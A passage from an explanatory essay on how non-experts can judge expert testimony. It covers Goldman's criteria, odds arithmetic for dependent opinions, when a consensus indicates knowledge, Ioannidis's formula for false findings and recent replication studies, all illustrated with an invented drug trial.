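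Experiments on searching and learning give Levy some support. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson, Godel and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged whether news articles were true. Searching online to check false articles made people more likely to believe them, and the effect was concentrated among those whose search engines returned low-quality results. The experiments used recent news stories, so they don't show that searching misleads people on subjects with a long record of good sources. A newly published trial is more like a recent news story, because a search may find little except repetitions of the original announcement.

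*Overconfidence Among Beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) reports six studies. In four of them, people learned tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. They were not overconfident at first, but after only a few cases they had formed theories about how to do the task, many of them wrong, and their confidence rose well above their accuracy. Ballantyne and Dunning have used these findings to caution people against doing their own research. Levy thinks the danger extends further, to everyone who is not an expert in the exact field.

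The 90/60 example shows why overconfidence is so damaging to anyone who weighs the evidence. Suppose you are right 60 per cent of the time but think you are right 95 per cent of the time. You will give your own opinion a likelihood ratio of 19 when it deserves 1.5. When you disagree with the 90 per cent expert, you will put the chance that the expert is right at 9/28, or about 32 per cent, when it is really 86 per cent. You will therefore overrule the expert in every disagreement and be right 60 per cent of the time instead of 90. You risk losing everything the expert had to offer for the tiny improvement over preemption that perfect weighing would bring. For most outsiders on technical questions, this risk is a better argument for preemption than any of the philosophical ones.

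### Making the choice

Deferring makes most sense when you can't follow the evidence, when the expert has already seen whatever you have, and when you would probably fall for the same misleading signs as everyone else. The reader's worry about the neighbour is such a case. Some patients get worse in almost any trial, and the specialist has already allowed for that, so the worry should carry almost no weight, whichever theory the reader prefers.

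Weighing the evidence yourself makes more sense when you know something the expert doesn't, such as how you reacted to a similar drug. The first step then is to tell the expert, who can better judge what it means. It also makes sense when you can settle the question as well as anyone, like whether there is a comet in the sky, or when the question takes only general skills, like noticing that a report contradicts itself. The same is true when you doubt an expert's honesty or when the question is about values. As Worsnip points out, an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads has no special authority on how to balance the risk of infection against the harm of keeping children out of school.

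If the experts are divided, neither deferring to them nor weighing the evidence yourself will help much. Like Hardwig, Michael Huemer thinks that the outsider should then suspend judgment. According to Worsnip, Huemer reasons that if trained people can't agree on a question, it must be very hard to answer with the evidence now available, so an amateur is even less likely to answer it correctly.

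## Find the experts and judge what their agreement is worth

Suppose the reader of the invented trial asks another specialist, who has studied the same report and thinks the treatment doesn't work. The reader can't defer to both. Hardwig would have the reader suspend judgment, but Goldman thinks an outsider can sometimes do better by finding reasons to believe that one expert has better grounds than the other. A patient who can't read a scan may still find out that one doctor has read thousands and the other ten.

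The problem is old. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman defines an expert as a person who has a large body of true beliefs about a field, far more than most people have, and the skill to answer new questions with it. This is stricter than Hardwig's definition, which requires only sustained and systematic inquiry. Someone who has studied a subject for life and is mostly wrong about it is an expert for Goldman only in a weak sense, as a person who knows the evidence and who believes what. Outsiders can't see which people have the true beliefs. They see reputations, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help them choose between two people who both have one:

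- the arguments the rivals give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- other experts' appraisals of the rivals, including degrees and other credentials;
- the rivals' interests and biases;
- the rivals' track records.

### Arguments

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric and exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the field, and an outsider can't tell whether they are true. Some use technical vocabulary the outsider doesn't know, but others are easy to understand, such as the statement that the laboratory stored the blood samples correctly. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and an outsider may be able to check them.

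Most of the premises in a technical argument are esoteric, and an outsider is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. The outsider therefore usually can't get what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, which requires a justified belief in both the premises and the support they give. For indirect argumentative justification, the outsider only has to watch how two experts argue and infer which of them knows more. If one answers every objection and the other never answers the main ones, the best explanation may be that the first knows the subject better, which would make that expert more likely to be right.

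The inference can easily go wrong. Goldman suggests that quick, smooth replies may also be a sign of knowledge, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay a lot for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes a narrower test. She calls it dialogic irrationality when someone keeps repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. In her example, a person who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the person simply repeats the claim. An outsider can see that this is not an answer without knowing any palaeontology.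 But Anderson adds that a false reply, such as that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, would have had the form of a rational response. The test therefore misses people who make up an answer to criticism.

Outsiders can also check whether a scientist has said what we should expect to observe if the hypothesis were false, and whether the papers the scientist cites make the claims attributed to them. *Evaluating scientific claims*, a Scientific American blog article, recommends both checks. They can expose sloppy work but, as the article admits, they hardly help against a scientist who has invented the data, because a careful fraud will get the logic and the citations right.

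### What each further opinion adds

If the arguments don't settle the matter, you might ask more specialists and side with the majority. Goldman objects with the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are as reliable as the guru, since they always give his answer, but once you know what he thinks, you learn nothing by asking them. The same is true of a rumour heard from four people who all got it from the same source.

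The arithmetic of odds makes this exact. Let H be the claim that the treatment works, X the event that one specialist endorses it, and Y the event that another specialist does. P(X | H) means the probability of X if H is true. The likelihood ratio for hearing both endorsements is

P(X | H) / P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H).

The part before the multiplication sign is what X is worth alone, and the part after it is what Y adds. Y adds something only if

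P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and not-H).

Once one specialist has endorsed the treatment, the other must be more likely to endorse it if it works than if it doesn't.

Suppose each specialist endorses 80 per cent of the treatments that work and 20 per cent of those that don't, so that one endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. As before, a reader who hasn't seen the trial report starts from odds of 1 to 4 that the treatment works. One endorsement raises them to 1 to 1. The table shows how a second specialist's endorsement changes the odds, depending on how often that specialist copies the first.

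| How often the other specialist copies | Other endorses if treatment works | Other endorses if it doesn't | Ratio added | Combined ratio | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 80% | 20% | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| half the time | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 6 | 60% |
| nine times in ten | 98% | 92% | 1.07 | 4.3 | 52% |
| always | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4 | 50% |

Copying the leader only half the time already removes most of the value of the extra opinion. Goldman points out that even someone who often disagrees with the leader can add nothing. A person who follows the leader 40 per cent of the time, whether the leader is right or wrong, is what he calls a non-discriminating reflector, and their opinion is worthless as extra evidence.

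A specialist can meet the condition either by reaching the conclusion separately, for example by running another experiment, or by testing a colleague's reasons hard enough that a mistake would probably have come to light. The specialists in the invented case have only one trial between them. If they rely only on its reported result, the combined ratio of their endorsements can't exceed the trial's own ratio of 16, however many of them endorse it, because a useless treatment that did well by luck would have persuaded them all. A specialist who can recognise a badly run trial does add something, since the reader had to take the trial's quality on trust.

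The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat experts as independent until we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagrees, because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same few colleagues. He allows that scientists criticise one another enough for an outsider to presume some independence, so near-unanimity counts for a good deal. But a modest majority can mislead if its members aren't independent. Suppose ten specialists, all following one teacher, say a treatment fails, while three who worked separately say it succeeds. If each specialist is right 80% of the time, each independent endorsement multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 4, and each independent denial divides them by 4. The three endorsements multiply the odds by 64, and the ten denials count as one, so the combined evidence favours the treatment by 16 to 1.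 If all thirteen had worked separately, the evidence would be about 16,000 to 1 against it. An outsider who knows only that the count was ten to three can't tell which case applies.

### Credentials and interests

A degree or a licence shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's command of the field's methods and basic facts. Goldman therefore treats credentials as another form of agreement. They are easy to look up, but they are worth no more than the judgment of the people who award them. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, whom Goldman mentions, argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically very doubtful despite their credentials.

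Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, sees the same danger in forensic science and psychology, where experts may certify one another and appear to agree although nobody has rigorously tested their main assumptions. He describes an English murder trial in which a self-described expert in the new field of ear prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on the victim's window. Another forensic scientist was slightly more cautious. The judge told jurors they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct, and they convicted. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, and the prosecution dropped the charges after tests showed that DNA from the mark was not the defendant's. The methods were so undeveloped that the jury could not have known whether the witness's confidence was justified.

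Information about interests is often easier to get and to understand. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations were unfavourable, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. If both groups looked at equally good drugs, the nonprofit analyses were always right, and the company ones never rejected a good drug, then the companies' analysts approved 33 of every 38 bad drugs, and their approval has a likelihood ratio of only 38/33, or about 1.15. The analysts may have been less biased than this, because companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs they expected to do well.

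Even in the worst case the ratio stays above 1, so an interest in the outcome is a reason to give a favourable report less weight, but it isn't evidence that the drug is bad. Comparing experts' interests doesn't help when everybody in a field has the same ones. Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because the whole field competes with others for money. An outsider will then find nobody in the field with a reason to point out the exaggeration.

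### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence an outsider can get. He answers the worry that only an astronomer could check an astronomer's past answers by pointing out that whether a statement is esoteric or exoteric depends on a person's position. For ordinary people in the year 2000, it was esoteric that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, and they could only have guessed whether it was true. On the day itself, anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it is. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions and they keep coming true, outsiders can conclude that this person has special knowledge and a method for using it, without learning any astronomy themselves.

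Repairs work the same way. You may not know what is wrong with your air conditioning, but you can tell that it runs again after the engineer replaces a part. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a success when thousands of answers were possible, as with the date of an eclipse or the steps that land a spacecraft on the moon. Luck is a much more likely explanation for correct yes-or-no forecasts. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten questions with even chances, about one of them will get all ten right, and you are likely to hear about that person.

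Some experts' track records can also be a reason to trust experts who have none. Goldman argues that if some experts have proved themselves, their opinions of other experts deserve some weight, and the people they train probably have similar knowledge. So checking a few track records can give an outsider grounds for trusting credentials across a field.

But Goldman admits that outsiders can only occasionally find out the track records of the particular experts who disagree. A juror can't leave the court to look them up. In medicine, it can also be hard for an outsider to tell whether a treatment worked. Goldman thinks a novice can see a treatment work if the patient recovers faster than untreated patients do, but someone who watches a single patient has no untreated patients for comparison. In the invented trial, some patients on the placebo will have got better too, so a doctor who prescribes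 a useless treatment will still have grateful patients.

### Fields where only an expert can recognise an expert

Whether outsiders can check experts' track record depends on the field. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if it produces results whose success an average adult can recognise. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because planes rarely fall out of the sky, and this gives outsiders a reason to trust the licences its engineers award one another. He calls fields without such results subtle. He says, for example, that he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage.

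A subtle field may still have links to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and outsiders can see that reactors and bombs work, which gives outsiders a reason to trust the physics too. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this indirect calibration. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a field that is both subtle and isolated from obvious ones, so that you already have to be an expert to tell who the experts are. He thinks morality and aesthetics are the likeliest examples. He leaves open how many sciences are cognitive islands, but he reports Elijah Millgram's view that every academic discipline is at least subtle. Millgram's evidence is that a university dean can't judge candidates for a post in another field and has to ask the department. The department's own members often just count a candidate's publications, which leaves the judgment to a still narrower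 group.

Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are useless because the only people who need their advice can't recognise them. Nguyen replies that most people who seek advice already know something. If an adviser keeps giving you arguments that you come to see are better than your own, you have grounds to think the adviser knows more than you do. A complete novice can't use this method, and it works for others only if their own judgment is roughly sound to begin with. If your judgment is badly wrong, you will pick advisers who are wrong in the same way, their agreement will make you more confident, and you will use that confidence to pick the next ones. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can happen to diligent, sincere people, and in a field like ethics, nothing outside the field can stop it.

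Nguyen says that isolation comes in degrees, and most research is not on an island in this strict sense. He uses the term "cognitive swamp" for a field that outsiders can check only with great difficulty, and thinks that high-end finance may have been one before the mortgage crash. Many new findings are probably just as hard for outsiders to check for a time. A working reactor is good evidence for the physics that its engineers used, but very weak evidence for a result that physicists announced last month and nobody has used yet.

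### Anderson's criteria and the web search

Anderson is more optimistic. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to trust on a scientific question of public importance by making four assessments.

**Expertise.** Anderson ranks people by their expertise in a field. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree or a professional degree in a distant applied field, scientists with doctorates in other fields, and scientists from other fields with a relevant skill, such as statisticians. Next are people with doctorates in the field, those who regularly publish in it, and those whose work other experts use. At the top are the field's leaders, whom outsiders can recognise by major prizes such as the Nobel. The weight of a person's word rises steeply over the last three levels.

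**Honesty.** Conflicts of interest count against a person, as do plagiarism or faked data, selective use of statistics, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

**Responsiveness to criticism.** Anderson distrusts people who avoid peer review, refuse without good reason to share data, or ignore refutations. She also counts it against them if they promote crackpot theories on other subjects or choose to associate with people who do.

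An outsider can look for consensus in surveys of the published research, surveys of the experts, and reports by bodies such as national academies of science. Anderson advises suspending judgment until there is a consensus, and then accepting it even if a few scientists dissent.

She tries this out on climate change, using only the first few results of a Google search and the prominent links in them. The top lasting result for "global warming" was then the Wikipedia article. It linked to a review of published papers in which 75 per cent endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25 per cent took no position and none rejected it. It also linked to a survey in which 97 per cent of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly, and to endorsements by 32 national academies. A petition on the other side had 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of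 the signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science. *Scientific American* contacted 30 who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher.

The example shows that an ordinary search can be enough, but climate change is an unusually easy case because it has a huge literature and other people had already counted the papers and polled the scientists. The search also succeeded because its top results were sound, which Anderson's outsider has to take on trust. An outsider looking into the invented trial would find no review, poll or academy report. Anderson would then advise suspending judgment. A reader who kept searching might do worse, as people did in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues when they looked up recent false news stories.

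Anderson accepts that many people who could make these judgments don't. She cites an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When the authors said that global warming was a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that they were trustworthy and knowledgeable experts, but only 23 per cent of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors said that the risk was low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent. Both groups were judging the experts by their conclusions, although there are plenty of other ways to judge expertise in climate science. Levy (2019) argues in *Due deference to denialism* that this need not be irrational. People decide whom to believe by looking for signs of competence and goodwill, and once a debate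 is deeply political, merely asserting one side's claim can make the speaker seem unreliable.

### Dissenters with credentials

The Covid-19 pandemic was a harder test, because some of the people who spread false claims ranked high on Anderson's ladder. Luc Montagnier, who made unfounded claims about the vaccines, had shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. Robert Malone had done pioneering research on mRNA vaccines, and Michael Yeadon, who said that vaccination was an attempt at "mass depopulation", had a doctorate in respiratory pharmacology and had been a vice president at Pfizer. *Misplaced trust in expertise* calls such people rogue experts, who have the relevant competence but systematically make claims that the evidence doesn't support. They differ from fake experts, who lack that competence, and from trespassers, whose competence is in another field, like the biological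 engineer Shiva Ayyadurai, who promoted vitamin C as a cure for Covid.

On this account, a rogue expert is someone whose confidence does not match the evidence. Being wrong or disagreeing with the majority is not enough. When the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars in 1877, people were right to trust him because his report was reasonable given the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell, however, insisted that the lines were canals dug by intelligent aliens, which nothing in the observations supported.

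Anderson's ladder alone would put Montagnier near the top, and her other criteria help only somewhat. Montagnier also defended strange ideas about homeopathy and the teleportation of DNA. Anderson counts crackpot theories against a person, but only if the general public knows they are baseless, and she gives homeopathy as an example that the public might not recognise. *Misplaced trust in expertise* points to other warning signs, such as a history of misconduct or citing retracted papers without saying they were retracted. Followers can explain these away, for instance by supposing that the authorities punished the scientist for speaking out.

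That leaves consensus as the main safeguard, and it should usually outweigh one distinguished dissenter. Suppose that 10,000 people have good credentials in a field, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of publicly rejecting a claim that is true and well supported. The chance that at least one of them will do so is more than 99.99 per cent. An eminent dissenter is therefore almost as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, so the existence of one is very weak evidence against the claim (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Hearing the same thing from a specialist picked at random would be stronger evidence, but guests on popular podcasts are not picked at random, because producers look for people with something surprising to say.

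The safeguard was weakest early in the pandemic, when people most needed it, because there had not been time for a stable consensus on many questions. *Misplaced trust in expertise* cites authors who observed attempts to make it look as if there was one, at the expense of dissenters who deserved a hearing. Many of those who believed Montagnier or Malone were trying to follow an expert. The trouble was not that people had stopped trusting scientists, since the share of American adults with good or high confidence in them was 76 per cent in early 2016 and 77 per cent in 2021.

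### When a consensus indicates knowledge

A consensus can be mistaken. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers and dismissed the theory that bacteria did. To support the bacterial theory, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria in 1984 and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work. An outsider who followed Anderson's advice in 1975 would have accepted the acid theory.

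Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that an outsider may infer from a consensus that the claim is true only if shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. The outsider therefore has to rule out other explanations. The experts may have been lucky, or they may all have shared a bias or relied on the same misleading evidence. They may also have agreed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists signed a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

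Aviezer Tucker proposed that knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus when it is uncoerced, large, and so varied in its membership that no shared interest or ideology could account for it. But Miriam Solomon holds that different biases can happen to push different people towards the same view. Miller thinks the ulcer case supports Solomon, because several separate causes favoured the acid theory over the bacterial one. An influential scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from selling antacids for years than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

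Tucker could reply that many separate biases are very unlikely to produce complete agreement. Miller answers that a real consensus is rarely complete. If each of 100 scientists has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is only about 0.6 per cent, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97 per cent. So a few dissenters are normal even when nearly everyone is persuaded, whether by evidence or by bias.

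Miller proposes three conditions, each of which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. **Social calibration.** The experts share standards of evidence, formal methods and basic assumptions about what they are studying. At a United Nations conference on population in Cairo in 1994, delegates agreed on a document that left terms such as "family planning" open to different readings, so there may have been no single claim that they all accepted.
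2. **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and the experts haven't ignored or suppressed evidence against it. Miller asks only for apparent agreement because scientists have no single accepted method for combining different kinds of evidence.
3. **Social diversity.** The experts differ in background, funding and outlook. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, with chemical and epidemiological studies that all agree. If you then learned that tobacco companies had supported every study, knowledge would no longer be the best explanation.

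Miller presents the last two conditions as an improvement on Goldman's demand for independence. He objects that experts who discuss a question and divide up the work often reach better conclusions than experts working alone, although they depend on one another. This is true, but Goldman's formula can allow for it. If a committee argues a question through and issues a joint verdict, that verdict counts as one piece of testimony, and its likelihood ratio may be far above 4. The verdict can't be counted again for every member who signs it.

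These conditions are useful because outsiders can partly check them. It isn't hard to find out who paid for the studies, or whether the evidence comes from laboratories and patient records as well as trials. If fifty specialists from many countries, none with ties to the manufacturer, endorsed the invented treatment on the basis of a single trial, they would meet the condition of diversity but not the condition of varied evidence. The hardest thing to check is whether the experts have ignored opposing evidence. In the ulcer case, the people who had such evidence had lower standing and were on the margins of the profession, where an outsider was unlikely to come across them.

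### When the experts stay divided

The reader whose two specialists disagree has no consensus to examine. If the specialists are equally reliable and independent, an endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 4 and a denial with a ratio of 1/4 cancel out, and the odds stay at 1 to 4. A reader who thought before asking that one in five such treatments works should still put the chance at 20 per cent. Hardwig's advice to suspend judgment can then be read as advice to keep that estimate rather than move it to 50 per cent.

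Goldman replies to Hardwig that the reader may know something that favours one specialist over the other. Suppose the specialist who endorses the treatment works for its manufacturer, and endorses 90 per cent of the company's treatments that work and 75 per cent of those that don't. That endorsement has a ratio of only 1.2, and the probability that the treatment works falls to about 7 per cent. If instead the doubter works for a competitor and is equally biased in the other direction, the probability rises to about 45 per cent. In both cases the reader has a good reason to trust one specialist more without having learned any medicine.

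Even so, 45 per cent is less than half, so the reader should still think that the treatment probably doesn't work, while trusting the specialist who endorses it more than the one who doubts it. Goldman separates the question of which expert deserves more credence from the question of whether to accept that expert's view outright.

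## Work out what a single study supports

A reader whose specialists disagree may turn to the trial report itself, parts of which anyone can check. The McGill Office for Science and Society, in *Doing Your Own Research a Little Bit Better*, advises non-scientists to find out whether the researchers studied people, mice or cells, whether they had a control group and assigned it at random, how many people took part, and who paid for the study. It compares trust in a study to a dial that each warning sign turns down a little. In a calculation of odds, the dial is the likelihood ratio, and its lowest setting is 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

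The invented trial does well on this list because it had a placebo group and a random draw. But the report leaves out much of what would change the reader's estimate.

### What readers can't see in a paper

Researchers running a trial decide which patients to exclude, which outcomes to measure and how to analyse them, and their report may describe only the choices they settled on. Suppose the treatment is useless, and the researchers measured one main outcome and seven secondary ones. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a favourable result by luck, independently of the others, the chance of at least one favourable result is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. Researchers who report whichever outcome was favourable will therefore announce success for about a third of useless treatments without inventing any data. A reader may catch them if they publicly registered the main outcome before the trial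 began. If they didn't, and their report leaves out the other seven outcomes, it will look like an honest one.

Other results never reach a journal. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Results that miss the threshold, called null results, are harder to publish. Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, estimated that 89.6 per cent of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were significant. The invented trial had 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If the sampled studies had the same power, only 80 per cent of their results should have been significant even if every hypothesis had been true.

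*Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 110 articles from leading journals and found another sign of missing results. The number of published results jumped sharply just past the threshold for significance, but the jump disappeared when the same data were analysed in other reasonable ways. The study also found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles, including large numbers of duplicated observations and mislabelled main treatment variables. Journal reviewers can miss such errors because they rarely see the data and code. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and found it for only 24 per cent.

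Papers also leave out the craft knowledge that makes a method work. *Three Dimensions of Expertise* (Collins, 2011) describes a common account of skill in which beginners follow rules consciously and experts act without thinking about them. People are unlikely to write down what they do without thinking. In the early 1970s, Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from written instructions alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. An outsider who reads that a laboratory used a standard measurement method can't tell how skilled the staff were at using it.

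### The probability that a significant finding is true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula that takes some of these problems into account. Suppose researchers in a field test c possible effects, and R is the ratio of real effects to non-existent ones among them. Then cR/(R + 1) of the effects are real and c/(R + 1) are not. Let β be the chance that a study misses a real effect, so that its power is 1 − β, and let α be the chance of a significant result when there is no effect. The expected numbers of significant findings are

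- true findings: (1 − β) × cR/(R + 1)
- false findings: α × c/(R + 1)

The probability that a significant finding is true, or its positive predictive value (PPV), is the number of true findings divided by the total. Both c and R + 1 cancel, leaving

PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α).

For the invented trial, R is 1/4, the power is 0.8 and α is 0.05, so the PPV is 0.20/0.25, or 80 per cent. The first calculation in odds gave the same answer, because its likelihood ratio of 16 is (1 − β)/α.

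Ioannidis then accounts for bias with u, the proportion of analyses that would not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway. He assumes u is the same for real and non-existent effects. The table shows the results for 1,000 treatments like the invented one if u is 30 per cent.

| | Treatment works | Treatment doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Significant without bias | 160 | 40 |
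| Null, but reported as positive | 12 | 228 |
| Reported as null | 28 | 532 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

Of the 440 favourable reports, 172 are true, which is 39 per cent. In symbols,

PPV = ((1 − β)R + uβR) / ((1 − β)R + uβR + α + u(1 − α)) = 0.215/0.55 = 0.39.

A bias of 30 per cent raises the share of working treatments that get a favourable report from 80 to 86 per cent, but it raises the share of useless ones from 5 to 33.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 16 to about 2.6. The seven secondary outcomes are enough to cause a bias that large, since 1 − 0.95⁷ is 0.30.

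The result depends heavily on u, which nobody can read off a report.

| Bias (u) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 80% |
| 10% | 5.7 | 59% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 47% |
| 30% | 2.6 | 39% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 30% |

Assuming a u of 10 per cent, Ioannidis calculates that a well-conducted trial with adequate power is right about 85 per cent of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand. Someone who knew that the researchers had registered their plan and kept to it might use the same u and arrive at 59 per cent. The reader of the invented trial doesn't know this, so 39 per cent is a more cautious estimate. That is nearly twice the 20 per cent the reader started with, so the trial supports the treatment, though the treatment still probably doesn't work. A successful replication would raise the figure, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens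 (2007) show in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*.

Unpublished null results can mislead readers as much as biased analysis. Suppose ten teams each run an unbiased trial of the same treatment. At least one team will get a favourable result for 40 per cent of useless treatments and for almost all working ones. A reader who knows only that some team reported a success should put the probability that the treatment works at 38 per cent. If the reader learned that the other nine teams found nothing, the probability would fall almost to zero, because most of the ten would have succeeded if the treatment worked. This is why Ioannidis thinks isolated findings are less trustworthy in fields where many teams are competing.

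He also argues that findings from small studies are less likely to be true because those studies have less power. If the invented trial had only 20 per cent power, the probability that its finding was true would fall to 50 per cent without bias and 25 per cent with it. Findings are also less likely to be true when researchers test many possibilities at once. In his example, a team checks 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia when about ten are really linked. With 60 per cent power and no bias, a variant that only just reaches significance has about a 0.12 per cent chance of being one of the ten.

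### Objections to the formula

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that there are more false findings than many people suspect. But they say Ioannidis's argument is partly circular, because under his model no study can provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any p-value, and that the findings in his own examples have anywhere from a 0.1 to an 85 per cent chance of being true.

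The objection has some force when applied to u. If bias stays at 30 per cent, even an enormous trial with no chance errors can raise the probability only to R/(R + u), or 45 per cent. But some kinds of bias are much less likely to produce very strong results than weak ones. The seven secondary outcomes have a 30 per cent chance of yielding at least one p-value below 0.05, but only a 0.7 per cent chance of yielding one below 0.001. A reader who sees a very small p-value can therefore worry less about dropped outcomes, although fraud or a botched draw could still explain it.

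The formula also treats every effect as either real or non-existent. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines this simplification. A treatment may work but much less well than reported, and a tiny benefit may be no more use to a patient than none.

### How often findings hold up

Several large projects have recently measured how often published findings hold up when checked. They used three checks that people often confuse. Reproduction means running the same analysis again on the same data. Testing robustness means analyzing the same data in other reasonable ways to see whether the result holds. Replication means repeating the study with new data.

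Brodeur and colleagues tested the first two on articles published in 2022 and 2023. The other results below come from SCORE, a research programme on papers published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science summarises the programme in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). In SCORE's robustness study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data behind it.

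| Check | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Brodeur and colleagues, 110 articles | more than 85% of claims reproduced |
| Reproduction | Miske and colleagues, 143 papers | 74% reproduced approximately, 54% precisely |
| Robustness | Brodeur and colleagues, 110 articles | 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction |
| Robustness | Aczel and colleagues, 100 papers | 74% of reanalyses led to the same conclusion |
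| Replication | Tyner and colleagues, 164 papers | 49% replicated |

Brodeur and colleagues chose journals that require researchers to share data and code, so they say their reproduction rate may be an upper bound. In the SCORE papers, checkers reproduced 91 per cent of results at least approximately when they had both data and code, but only 38 per cent when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

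The robustness rate in the 110 articles was 71 per cent for economics and 78 per cent for political science. The rate fell to 45 per cent when the checkers changed how they measured the outcome, though they made few such changes. More experienced teams found lower robustness, which suggests that less experienced teams missed some problems. Even so, only three articles lost all their significant results. Analyses can also reach the same conclusion with very different effect sizes. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses that Aczel and colleagues collected gave almost the same effect size as the original.

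Replication is the most demanding of these checks. Tyner and colleagues counted a replication as successful if it gave a significant result with the same pattern as the original. They report these rates by field:

| Field | Papers tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47% |
| Economics | 24 | 43% |
| Education | 13 | 63% |
| Political science | 15 | 52% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% |
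| Sociology | 18 | 51% |

Chance could easily produce differences this large in samples this small, so this evidence gives an outsider no reason to trust education research more than economics. The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. This means a typical effect explained about 6 per cent of the variation among people in the original studies and about 1 per cent in the replications.

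When 49 per cent of findings replicate, the share that are true depends on how often replications confirm true findings and false ones. Suppose a replication confirms a false finding 2.5 per cent of the time. If it confirms every true finding, about 48 per cent of the original findings were true. If it confirms only 80 per cent of them, because many real effects are smaller than first reported, the figure rises to about 60 per cent. Tyner and colleagues also point out that a study and its replication may share a flaw that gives both the same misleading result.

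Given these rates, an outsider can start by assuming that a newly published claim in the social sciences has roughly an even chance of replicating. This estimate doesn't replace the 39 per cent for the invented trial, which belongs to another field and rests on its own assumptions. According to the Center for Open Science, measures of credibility across the SCORE programme were only weakly related, so an outsider can't substitute one check for another. Knowing that a result reproduces, for example, is little help in predicting whether it will replicate.

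### Predicting which studies will replicate

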